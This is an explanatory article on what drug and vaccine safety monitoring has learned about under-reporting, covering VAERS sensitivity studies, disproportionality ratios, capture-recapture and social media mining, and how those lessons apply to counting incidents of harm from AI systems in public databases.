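# Social media posts as signals of rare harms from AI systems: what drug-safety monitoring learned about under-reporting

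## How rare harms are found after a product is released

Post-market safety monitoring is the search for harms from a product after the public has begun to use it. The oldest large monitoring systems cover medicines. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957, caused limb defects in thousands of newborns before doctors made the connection, and over the next decade governments opened national offices to collect doctors' reports of suspected side effects. Pharmacovigilance, the post-market monitoring of medicines and vaccines, grew out of those offices. It still depends heavily on voluntary reports, and most side effects are never reported. Regulators and researchers have therefore spent more than a decade testing whether patients' social media posts can reveal some of the unreported ones.

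Developers of AI systems face much the same problem. After a chatbot or a driverless car passes its tests, it encounters more people and more situations than the tests covered. When something goes wrong, some of those people describe it on X or Reddit without telling the company or any authority. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), AI lacks both the institutions to support consistent reporting and the methods to interpret what people do report.

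### What a clean test leaves open

If none of n people has suffered a harm, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The rule assumes that each person independently suffers the harm with probability p, so the chance that all n escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

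If a drug trial has 3,000 participants and no cases of liver failure, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1 in 1,000, which would be unacceptably high for a headache pill. Rarer harms are even easier to miss. The trial would have about a 74% chance of seeing no cases if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, and about a 97% chance if it were 1 in 100,000. A company would have to enrol about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

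Even at such low rates, a harm can affect thousands of people if a product has hundreds of millions of users. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. Among 800 million users, a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 would affect 8,000 people.

The rule also overstates what a test can detect, because it assumes that the people in the test resemble the people who will use the product, and that the harm appears before the test ends. Drug trials often leave out pregnant women and patients with several illnesses, and a six-month trial of any size will miss a reaction that takes three years to appear. In *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis*, Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura (2025) say that the studies behind a drug's approval leave both delayed and rare reactions uncertain.

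The assumption of a fair sample looks even weaker for AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that new capabilities can appear unexpectedly after deployment, and that a single general-purpose model can do many kinds of harm in the many settings where it is used. If three thousand test prompts produce no harm, the 3/n bound still applies only to prompts like the ones testers thought of. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, also warn that a product can keep its brand name while the underlying system changes substantially. Evidence about a drug's safety accumulates because a tablet contains the same molecule for decades, but part of the evidence about a chatbot goes out of date with each new model.

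### From a suspicion to a signal

Monitoring after release starts with a suspicion. A patient falls ill some days after starting a medicine, and she, her doctor or her pharmacist wonders whether the medicine caused it. If one of them chooses to tell the regulator or the manufacturer, the result is called a spontaneous report. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected event. An age or a set of initials is enough to identify the patient. The report does not need to prove that the product caused the event. The system depends on this, because doctors who had to prove causation first would hardly ever report.

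Staff then code the report by translating what the reporter wrote about the patient's kidneys into a standard term from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, a shared vocabulary that lets a computer count reports of the same problem together. The vocabulary has separate terms for "acute kidney injury" and "subacute kidney injury", so the coder's choice affects the counts. The coded report goes into a large database, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's FAERS for medicines, the European Union's EudraVigilance, or the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS).

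Analysts search these databases for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove the link. Nobody can read the millions of reports on file, so software first picks out events that are reported unusually often with particular drugs. The usual tool is a table of four counts. Here is one with invented numbers for a drug X and an event Y.

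| | Reports of event Y | Reports of all other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 200 | b = 800 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 16,000 |

Among reports about drug X, the odds that the event is Y are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Among reports about every other drug they are 1,000 to 16,000, or 0.0625. Dividing 0.25 by 0.0625 gives the reporting odds ratio, which simplifies to ad/bc:

(200 × 16,000) / (800 × 1,000) = 4

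If event Y made up the same share of reports for every drug, about 67 of the 1,000 reports on drug X would mention it, but 200 do. The usual threshold is at least three reports (some analysts want five) and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024). Here the interval runs from about 3.4 to 4.7, so drug X and event Y go on the list for follow-up.

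The list is long and partly wrong, whatever the size of the database. For each entry, somebody has to check whether the reaction is already in the product's official documents, then read the reports to see whether the timing fits, whether the patients have something else in common, and whether the reports are good enough to judge from. Cutroneo and colleagues use "signal" only for a result that might survive this review, and call the number alone a "signal of disproportionate reporting". The distinction matters in practice because outside researchers can download the coded fields of FAERS but not the narratives, which contain private medical details, so many published analyses report only the number.

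### Why a ratio of 4 is not a fourfold risk

The table shows that event Y makes up a larger share of the reports for drug X than of the reports for other drugs, but it is easy to misread this as drug X making event Y four times as likely. *Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis and vaccination*, a study of reports about a rare brain inflammation, makes this mistake in its methods section, where it interprets a ratio above 1 as meaning that the reaction is "more frequent" with the drug of interest than with other drugs.

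The table leaves out people who took drug X and were fine. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* gives this as the reason spontaneous reports cannot yield a proper estimate of risk. The 200 reports of event Y might come from 10,000 users of drug X, which would be 1 in 50, or from 10 million, which would be 1 in 50,000. The ratio is 4 either way. Turning a count of harms into a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of people exposed to a product, the number of uses or the number of miles. An analyst would also need to know what fraction of cases people had reported.

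The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to event Y. Suppose drug X gets a new coating that upsets people's stomachs, and 800 extra reports of nausea arrive. Now b is 1,600 and the ratio falls to 2, although the number of patients who have had event Y is the same.

Still, the method can tolerate some under-reporting. If users of drug X report everything half as often as other patients do, a and b both halve and the ratio stays at 4. If people everywhere neglect to report event Y, a and c shrink together and the ratio again stays the same. Only a bias specific to the pairing distorts the result, such as one caused by a television programme about drug X and event Y. The method therefore works without a denominator, but it depends on having a large pool of reports on other products, all coded in one vocabulary.

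AI currently has no such pool. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that the best-known public archive of AI incidents hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the full collection. An analyst who wanted to fill in the four cells for a chatbot and a type of harm would have to code the incidents first.

### Public collections of AI incidents

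An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Three public collections try to list such events, and all rely mainly on information that is already public.

The AI Incident Database, owned by the US non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, records any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. According to Atherton and McGregor, a system is not implicated if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as a near harm if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or social media post, and human editors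 decide whether it describes a new incident or adds a report to an existing one. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database in the first half of 2026. By mid-November the newest entry on its front page was number 1828, but the total may be lower because editors can retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is almost entirely automated. Software takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities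 or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, 14,530 in all. In mid-November 2026 the monitor listed about 19,027.

According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) started in June 2019 as one professional's private project on reputational risk. It later became an open, independent repository and had more than 850 entries in 2022. As its name suggests, it covers controversies as well as harms, and algorithms that few people would call AI. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires that the event "becomes public", which excludes harms that stay private.

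The OECD monitor's larger size is a poor guide to how much harm it finds. Its software processes news in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a month later can be counted as a second incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm, they found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories. The AI Incident Database, with far fewer entries, had six. The OECD monitor's automatic labels are also imprecise. In November 2026 it classed a Microsoft outage as an AI incident, even though the machine-written explanation included the company's denial that AI was the cause. It also listed as a hazard a survey in which financial firms said they were worried about AI.

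The smaller database has a different weakness because it depends on very few people. The AI Incident Database leaderboard credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, out of a total of 5,866 submissions counted by Mengesha and colleagues. The topics Atherton chooses to research therefore shape the record. Between May and July 2026 the database gained 148 incident numbers, and at least 15 of them concern manipulated media in Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports about fake videos around Kosovo's election and then worked backwards through the local press. He rightly warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, though his search also recovered cases that the international press had mostly ignored. Similar searches for every small country would presumably find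 many more.

The number of recorded incidents is the product of how much people use a system, how often a use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts mix all three. They report that ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. If harm per user and journalists' interest had stayed constant, that growth alone would have multiplied recorded incidents by about six.

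For a harm to be recorded, someone has to notice it, recognise AI as the cause, keep some trace of it and tell somebody. The story then has to be picked up by a database and judged to be within scope. If half of the harms that reached each of these six steps got through it, fewer than 2 in 100 would be recorded. The half is only an illustration, and the true fractions surely differ by type of harm. A chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking customer passes nearly every step, but when a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a poorer country, nobody may notice.

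The OECD has no count of users, so its monitor uses a measure similar to the reporting odds ratio, plotting incidents as a share of all AI news. The OECD notes that this share has fallen even as incidents seem to attract more attention. The measure has the same weakness as the drug table, since a surge in articles about chip factories and stock prices would lower it with no change in harm.

### Other ways for a harm to reach the record

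News is only one route. The main ones differ in who has to act before a harm leaves a trace.

| Route | What puts the harm on record | Drug example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | Someone chooses to tell a regulator, company or database | A patient's report to VAERS | A submission to the AI Incident Database |
| Mandatory report | A law or order obliges a company or professional to file | A manufacturer forwarding a serious case | A driverless-car operator's crash report |
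| News-based collection | A journalist publishes, and a person or program picks up the story | Little used | The OECD monitor |
| Social media mining | Researchers search posts that people wrote for other purposes | Patients' posts about their medicines | Posts on X or Reddit about chatbots |
| Active surveillance | Someone searches records or logs for harms instead of waiting for reports | Hospital and insurance records | A company's logs of conversations |

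Active surveillance draws on records that include people who came to no harm, so the data already contain the denominator needed to calculate a rate. AI companies are unusually well placed to do it because every conversation with a chatbot passes through their servers. But the logs cover only what happened on the screen. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in commercial generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the failures. Those were technical faults on the provider's own machines, and a harm that happens in someone's home after the conversation ends should be harder to detect.

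Mandatory reports do not depend on goodwill, but they cover only what the law requires, and so far the law requires little for AI. Social media mining depends on neither goodwill towards a regulator nor a legal duty, but the volume of posts makes it difficult. A researcher may want a few hundred posts out of millions, so a program or a team of readers has to sort them, and the value of the result depends on how well they do it.

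Three measures describe the quality of such sorting. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant posts that the search flagged. Kappa measures how much two classifications agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement.

High precision is hard to reach when harms are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 posts describe a real harm, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will flag 90 true cases and 999 false ones, a precision of about 8%. Rarity also makes raw agreement between readers misleadingly high. Two readers who each label a tenth of the posts as harmful would agree on 82% of all posts by chance, so if they agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44.

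The same measures apply when a language model classifies the reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers at classifying reports from the AI Incident Database. If models can do this consistently, they could also provide the uniform coding that AI incident records still lack.

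## How much drug and vaccine reporting systems miss

To learn how many side effects never reach a regulator, researchers have to find the side effects themselves. They might read the notes of every patient admitted to a hospital over several months, or question everyone who filled a certain prescription, and record each suspected reaction. Then they check how many of those reactions the regulator has received as spontaneous reports. If they find 100 reactions and the regulator has reports of 6 of them, the under-reporting rate is 94% and the reporting sensitivity is 6%.

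In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) found 37 studies from 12 countries that had made this kind of comparison, with 43 estimates between them. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. Across that range, the share of reactions reported falls from 18% to 2%, a ninefold difference. Scaling up ten reports of liver failure would therefore give about 56 cases at one end and 500 at the other.

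Doctors report serious reactions more often than mild ones, but most serious reactions still go unreported. In five general-practice studies that allowed the comparison, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was still 95% for the more serious reactions. In another 19 studies, each covering a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

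All of these figures depend on the quality of the search. A team reading hospital notes will miss patients who stayed at home and reactions that nobody wrote down, so the true under-reporting rate could be higher. But a thorough search also picks up many minor reactions, such as dry mouth and mild rashes, that the regulator may never have wanted reported, and some illnesses that the drug did not cause. Counting these can make the rate look too high. The 94% is the midpoint of a very mixed set of studies, so it would be a mistake to use it as a conversion factor for any particular drug.

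### VAERS has no single capture rate

Vaccine researchers usually compare rates instead of matching patients one by one. In *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, Rosenthal and Chen (1995) divided the number of reports of an event by the number of vaccine doses to get a reporting rate. They then divided that by the event's rate in controlled studies to get the reporting system's sensitivity. For VAERS, sensitivity was 68% for polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1% for rash after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

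Under-reporting was even more extreme for headaches after smallpox vaccination. According to figures in *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*, an analysis of VAERS found 95 headaches among 665,000 vaccinated people, or about 1 in 7,000. When researchers actively monitored 526 vaccinated military personnel, they also found 95 headaches, or nearly 1 in 5. Many of those people would have had a headache that week anyway, but the rates differ more than a thousandfold, which coincidence cannot explain, because hardly anyone files a government report about a headache.

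*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) gives the most useful recent estimates. It covers anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. It takes the "true" rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a group of US healthcare organisations whose electronic records link each vaccination to later diagnoses. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the number of Datalink patients on which each "true" rate is based. For anaphylaxis, this number is the published rate multiplied by the number of doses.

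| Event and vaccine | Datalink rate per million doses | VAERS rate per million doses | VAERS sensitivity | Datalink cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, MMR | 5.14 | 1.31 | 25% | 3 |
| Anaphylaxis, seasonal flu | 1.53 | 0.2 | 13% | 17 |
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 pandemic flu | 2.11 | 1.6 | 76% | 3 |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic flu | 6.08 | 1.33 | 22% | 9 |
| Guillain-Barré, human papillomavirus (HPV) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 64% | 1 |
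| Guillain-Barré, 2012–13 seasonal flu | 4.94 | 0.59 | 12% | 14 |

The arithmetic is right, but the high figures are much less certain than the low ones. The 64% for Guillain-Barré after the HPV vaccine is based on one patient. If the Datalink had included a second, the estimate would have been 32%. The 76% for anaphylaxis after the pandemic flu vaccine is based on three patients and is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity of about a quarter or more. Miller and colleagues suggest that health agencies' efforts to promote reporting during the pandemic may have raised it. That is plausible, but three patients are weak evidence. The two lowest figures are based on more cases and are compatible with true sensitivities of roughly 7% to 22%. The 12% is probably also a little too low, because the VAERS rate was calculated from doses distributed, some of which were never given.

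A comparison within VAERS is better evidence that local practice affects reporting. After the pandemic flu vaccine, VAERS received five reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome from about 1.5 million vaccinated men aged 17 to 44 in the US military, and eight from about 8.6 million vaccinated civilian men of the same ages. The military reporting rate was 3.6 times as high, which Miller and colleagues think may be due to the military's policy on reporting. These numbers are small too, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Participants in the *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997) also discussed a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finding that VAERS reporting rates varied substantially between states.

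### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

Comparing reports with hospital notes or the Datalink works only if those sources are nearly complete. Capture-recapture estimation is meant to work without a complete source. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch are marked. Drug-safety researchers use two incomplete lists of patients in place of the two catches.

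Suppose 200 infants develop a bowel obstruction after a vaccine. VAERS has reports on 80 of them, a search of hospital records finds 100, and 40 infants are on both lists. VAERS therefore has 40% of the infants on the hospital list. If it also has 40% of all the infants who fell ill, its 80 reports imply 80 / 0.4 = 200 cases. In general, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases and share m of them, the estimated total is:

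N = n₁n₂ / m

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an infant on the hospital list is neither more nor less likely to be in VAERS than any other infant who fell ill. This assumption is often false, because severe cases tend to end up on every list.

For example, suppose that 100 of the 200 cases are severe and 100 are mild. VAERS receives 70 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones, and the hospital search finds 90 severe and 10 mild, so the lists still contain 80 and 100 infants. Even if the lists are independent within each group, they now share about 63 severe cases and 1 mild one. The formula gives 80 × 100 / 64 = 125 cases. This estimate is 75 cases too low, so VAERS appears to have received 64% of cases when it actually received 40%.

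The estimate can also be too high. If doctors who have already reported a case to their hospital feel they have done their duty and skip VAERS, the overlap between the lists shrinks and the estimate rises. A misspelt name has the same effect, because one infant then looks like two. With only two lists, nobody can tell from the counts alone whether the assumption holds. Analysts can add a third list, or they can estimate severe and mild cases separately, which would give the correct total of 200 in the example. But no adjustment can recover a kind of case that has no chance of getting onto any list.

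Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues applied the method in 2001 to intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. They estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47% of the cases that followed rotavirus vaccination, according to Miller and colleagues. That estimate is too high if severe cases were more likely to appear on both of their lists.

### Where "fewer than 1%" comes from

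The best-known figure for VAERS is that it receives reports of fewer than 1% of vaccine side effects. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, cited it in a February 2025 interview, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *RFK Jr. disparages existing vaccine safety monitoring systems*. BioSpace's *RFK Jr. Eyes Changes to Vaccines Injury Surveillance System to Deduce 'Culprit'* reports that he cited it again at an event where he discussed plans to change the system. Both times, the figure came from a 2010 grant report by Lazarus and Klompas, *Electronic Support for Public Health–Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (ESP:VAERS)*.

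Lazarus and Klompas's team wrote software that monitored the electronic records of Atrius Health, a large group practice around Boston. For 30 days after each vaccination, the software checked for diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions that might indicate a reaction. Between June 2006 and October 2009, it covered about 1.4 million doses given to 376,452 people and flagged 35,570 possible reactions, or 2.6% of vaccinations. The team did not measure how much VAERS misses.

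A flag meant only that something in the record matched the software's rules. Many people see a doctor for a new complaint in any given month, and the report gives no rate for unvaccinated patients to subtract. The team planned for doctors to review the flags and send the convincing ones to VAERS. It would then compare its results with existing VAERS data and run a randomised trial to see whether the software increased reporting. The comparison and the trial did not happen. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs VAERS jointly with the FDA, was restructuring, and the team's contacts there stopped answering. The funding agency's summary, AHRQ's *Electronic Support for Public Health* (2010), marks this aim as "Not Achieved".

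Nobody established how many of the 35,570 flags were real reactions, or how many of those had reached VAERS. The "fewer than 1%" figure appears in a background sentence with no citation. The closest published figure is Rosenthal and Chen's for MMR rash. Lazarus and Klompas may have had it in mind, but that is a guess. Just before giving the vaccine figure, they write that under 0.3% of all adverse drug events and 1–13% of serious ones reach the FDA, but they don't distinguish by severity for vaccines. According to the Public Health Communications Collaborative, one of the researchers has since explained that the vaccine figure reflects the many reactions too mild to be worth reporting.

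On that reading, the claim is probably about right for rashes and headaches, but it is wrong by a factor of ten or more for the severe reactions Miller and colleagues examined, where the lowest estimate was 12%.

The software was a sensible idea, and Klompas kept working on it. *Harnessing Electronic Health Records to Enhance Reporting* (Yih, Klompas and colleagues, 2019) presented a second phase. Something similar is now part of US policy. On 8 October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced a set of actions on vaccine injuries, four of which the physician Jake Scott describes in a CIDRAP opinion piece, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*. HHS will require electronic health records to capture vaccine-related adverse events, and it will let people file VAERS reports from a phone. It has opened a clinic for people who report health problems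 after vaccination. It has also proposed paying doctors for reports of suspected vaccine injuries, which *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes as reimbursement.

Scott objects to the payment and the clinic because both collect unchecked claims that a vaccine caused an illness, so recorded injuries would rise whether or not real ones did. He does not object to easier forms. His criticism is fair when applied to anyone who would treat the number of reports as the number of injuries. The CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* page already warns that reports may be incomplete, coincidental or unverified.

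The FDA has also begun to merge its databases into a single platform called AEMS. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* reports that the platform covers drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal foods. The FDA lists VAERS among the older systems that AEMS will replace and says AEMS will display VAERS data. The platform should make reports easier to search, but it does little to reduce under-reporting.

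### Why people do not report

In 1976 the British doctor William Inman listed reasons why doctors fail to report side effects and called them the "seven deadly sins". Researchers have based surveys on his list ever since. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers and sorted the answers into an expanded version of the list.

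The headline result is that 86.2% of the papers mentioned "ignorance" as a reason for under-reporting, which does not mean that 86.2% of professionals were ignorant. The right-hand column of the table below shows how many respondents gave each reason, on average, in the papers that mentioned it.

| Reason for not reporting | Papers that mention it | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know what, how or where to report | 86% | 38% |
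| Has no time or interest, or puts it off | 85% | 33% |
| Believes that drugs on the market are safe and their serious reactions already known | 46% | 29% |
| Fears looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Thinks it nearly impossible to know whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| Cannot get hold of the form | 34% | 37% |
| Hears nothing back after reporting | 9% | 29% |

Far more papers list ignorance than missing forms as a reason for not reporting, but respondents cited the two about equally often. The difference in paper counts mostly reflects how often researchers asked about each. Only six papers mention lack of feedback, but 29% of their respondents cited it. The surveys may also make doctors seem more diligent about reporting than they are, because none of the 65 papers described the people who did not reply, and doctors who ignore a questionnaire about reporting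 probably ignore the reporting form too.

Doctors who wait for proof, or who assume that all the serious reactions are already known, misunderstand what spontaneous reporting is for.

Patients can report directly in many countries, though far fewer researchers have asked them why they do not. Many do not know they can. Others think reporting is the doctor's job, or assume the reaction is already well known. Some stop taking the medicine, feel better and forget about the reaction.

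### What raises reporting

If ignorance is a large part of the problem, teaching should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, covers 15 studies with about 62,000 participants. The best-supported approach was to give professionals a teaching session, a reminder card and a reporting form. Across five studies, this tripled reports, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 5.9 times. The increase was larger for the reports regulators most need, at 4.7-fold for previously unknown reactions and almost ninefold for new drugs.

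In another study, researchers added questions about side effects to hospital discharge forms, and the number of reports doubled. Shalviri and colleagues judged the evidence too poor to say whether most other ideas work, including letters, emails, links in electronic records and financial incentives.

The reviewers rated the evidence for both the teaching package and the discharge form as low-certainty, and all 15 studies took place in large hospitals in rich countries. García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the effect of teaching fades, so it has to be repeated. Even tripling the share of reactions reported, from 6% to 18%, would leave most of them unreported.

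A more serious gap is that none of the 15 studies counted false reports, so a programme that increased only the number of mistaken reports would have looked like a success. Shalviri and colleagues also left out vaccine reporting. Both gaps matter for the HHS plan to pay doctors, because no trial in their review shows whether paying for VAERS reports would produce more useful ones.

### What missing reports do to a signal

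Under-reporting that affects all drugs or all events alike does not distort the reporting odds ratio, but a bias specific to one drug and one event does. To see how much this matters for a signal, suppose the counts behind the earlier ratio of 4 include every event that happened, and doctors report only some of them.

| | Y with drug X | Other events with drug X | Y with other drugs | Other events with other drugs | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
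|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that happened | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 4 (3.4–4.7) |
| Doctors report 5% of Y and 10% of other events | 10 | 80 | 50 | 1,600 | 4 (2.0–8.2) |
| The same, but they recognise Y half as often with drug X | 5 | 80 | 50 | 1,600 | 2 (0.8–5.2) |

In the second row, at least 90% of every kind of event is missing, but the ratio is still 4. The interval is wider because there are fewer reports, but it stays above 1, so drug X remains on the list for follow-up. In the third row, only five more reports are missing, but the ratio falls to 2, the interval includes 1, and drug X drops off the list.

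The reason is that the observed ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by a factor made up of the four reporting rates, one for each cell of the original table:

observed ratio = true ratio × (r_a × r_d) / (r_b × r_c)

In the second row this factor is (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.05) = 1. In the third row, r_a falls to 0.025, so the factor falls to one half. Stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity, has the opposite effect. If news coverage doubled r_a alone, the ratio would rise to 8 with no additional illnesses.

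The third row describes a common situation. If drug X treats heart disease and event Y is a heart attack, doctors will tend to blame the disease. Miller and colleagues suspect something similar happens with Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination, because the neurologists who treat it do not usually give vaccines and may not know that the patient recently had one.

The difference in VAERS sensitivity between 68% for polio and under 1% for a rash would not distort the ratios if the sensitivity for each event were the same after every vaccine. A difference between vaccines for the same event, such as 13% and 76% for anaphylaxis, is more concerning because it could distort them. The distortion would be smaller if the pandemic publicity also increased reports of everything else after the same vaccine, since r_b would then rise along with r_a. Paying doctors for reports would likewise inflate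 the counts in VAERS more than the ratios, unless the extra reports were concentrated on whichever vaccine and illness were in the news.

The main effect of uniform under-reporting is delay. An analyst who waits for three reports before looking at a drug will wait, on average, for 3 cases if doctors report everything, 60 if they report 5%, and 120 if they report 2.5%. If event Y affects 40 users a year, the wait is about 18 months at 5% reporting and three years at 2.5%, and people go on taking the drug in the meantime. For a rarely used drug, three reports may never arrive. If only 30 people will ever suffer event Y and doctors report 5% of cases, the chance of getting three reports is about one in five.

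A reporting system that misses many cases can still detect a harm quickly when the harm is severe and unusual. According to Scott's article for CIDRAP, in July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing further doses of RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, after VAERS had received reports of 15 infants with intussusception. Later studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants confirmed the risk, and the vaccine left the market. There would have been about 32 cases at the time of the recommendation if VAERS had received reports of 47% of them, and about 1,500 if it had received reports of 1%.

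## The European WEB-RADR project and other tests of social media for finding drug side effects

Some patients who never report a drug reaction to a regulator describe it online. In 2014 the European Commission and the drug industry's European federation launched WEB-RADR (RADR stands for "recognising adverse drug reactions"), a project in which regulators, academics and drug companies tested whether such posts could help find side effects. Its main finding was that screening Twitter (now X) and Facebook worked very badly. Researchers still disagree about whether the posts or the software used to screen them caused the poor results.

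### From a post to a possible signal

Most people would immediately read a post such as "day 3 on amoxicilin and im covered in spots" as describing a rash from an antibiotic. Software has to work this out in stages, and it can miss the post at any of them. *Utility of social media and crowd-intelligence data for pharmacovigilance* (Tricco, Zarin and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 70 documents on such systems and set out the usual stages.

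The software starts by searching for the drug's name, but a search for only the correct spelling would miss "amoxicilin". Kürzinger, Schück and colleagues (2018), in *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France*, added brand names and common misspellings to their searches, but nobody can list every nickname in advance. Searches for famous brand names also return irrelevant posts. Zhou and Hultgren (2020), in *Complementing the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System*, searched Twitter for the ten most prescribed drugs in the United States and had to discard song lyrics about the tranquilliser Xanax and a joke about a man who slept as if he had taken 20 of them.

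The next step is to separate people who took the drug from journalists and advertisers. Zhou and Hultgren excluded tweets that contained links, which removes most news and advertising but also drops patients who link to articles about their own symptoms. Kürzinger and colleagues looked for signs of personal use, such as first-person pronouns. The results depend heavily on this step. In one study, Coloma and colleagues read 2,537 posts about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, and heart problems. Only 10 described anyone's own experience, and the number of posts tended to rise when regulators acted, according to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box*. Yet Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, found that only 13 of the 60 studies they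 reviewed tried to tell personal experience from other mentions.

Then the software has to find the symptom and translate a phrase such as "covered in spots" into the standard term "rash". Slides on WEB-RADR from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) list "googly eyed", "seeing weird" and "visual snow" among the ways patients describe trouble with their sight. Kürzinger and colleagues added everyday expressions to the official medical dictionary and tested the result on 157 messages, where the software found 71% of the medical concepts. Some of what it found was useless, such as the word "weight", which could mean that a patient had gained it or lost it.

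A post can mention a drug and a symptom that the drug didn't cause. If someone writes that she took zolpidem, a sleeping pill, because she couldn't sleep, her insomnia is the reason for the treatment, not a side effect. The software also has to discard symptoms that began before the person took the drug, and questions from people worried about a reaction they have only read about.

It then removes duplicates, because a complaint that 500 people share would otherwise look like 500 patients. It counts the remaining posts for each pair of drug and event, and analysts can put these counts into the same four-cell table they use for spontaneous reports. The bottom row is for posts about other drugs, so Kürzinger and colleagues ran 327 randomly chosen drugs through the same process. This is how many messages about their three main drugs remained after each stage.

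| | Insulin glargine (diabetes) | Teriflunomide (multiple sclerosis) | Zolpidem (insomnia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages about someone taking the drug | 3,326 | 102 | 4,584 |
| Of these, messages with a medical term | 2,335 | 61 | 3,732 |
| Of these, messages with a possible side effect | 1,799 | 41 | 2,998 |
| Different drug–event pairs | 194 | 33 | 318 |

Losses compound across stages. If software finds 71% of symptoms and each of three other stages keeps 80% of relevant posts, about 36% of those posts make it through. The 80% is only an illustration, because real figures for whole systems are scarce. Tricco and colleagues found that some documents gave the accuracy of single steps, but none gave it for the whole system.

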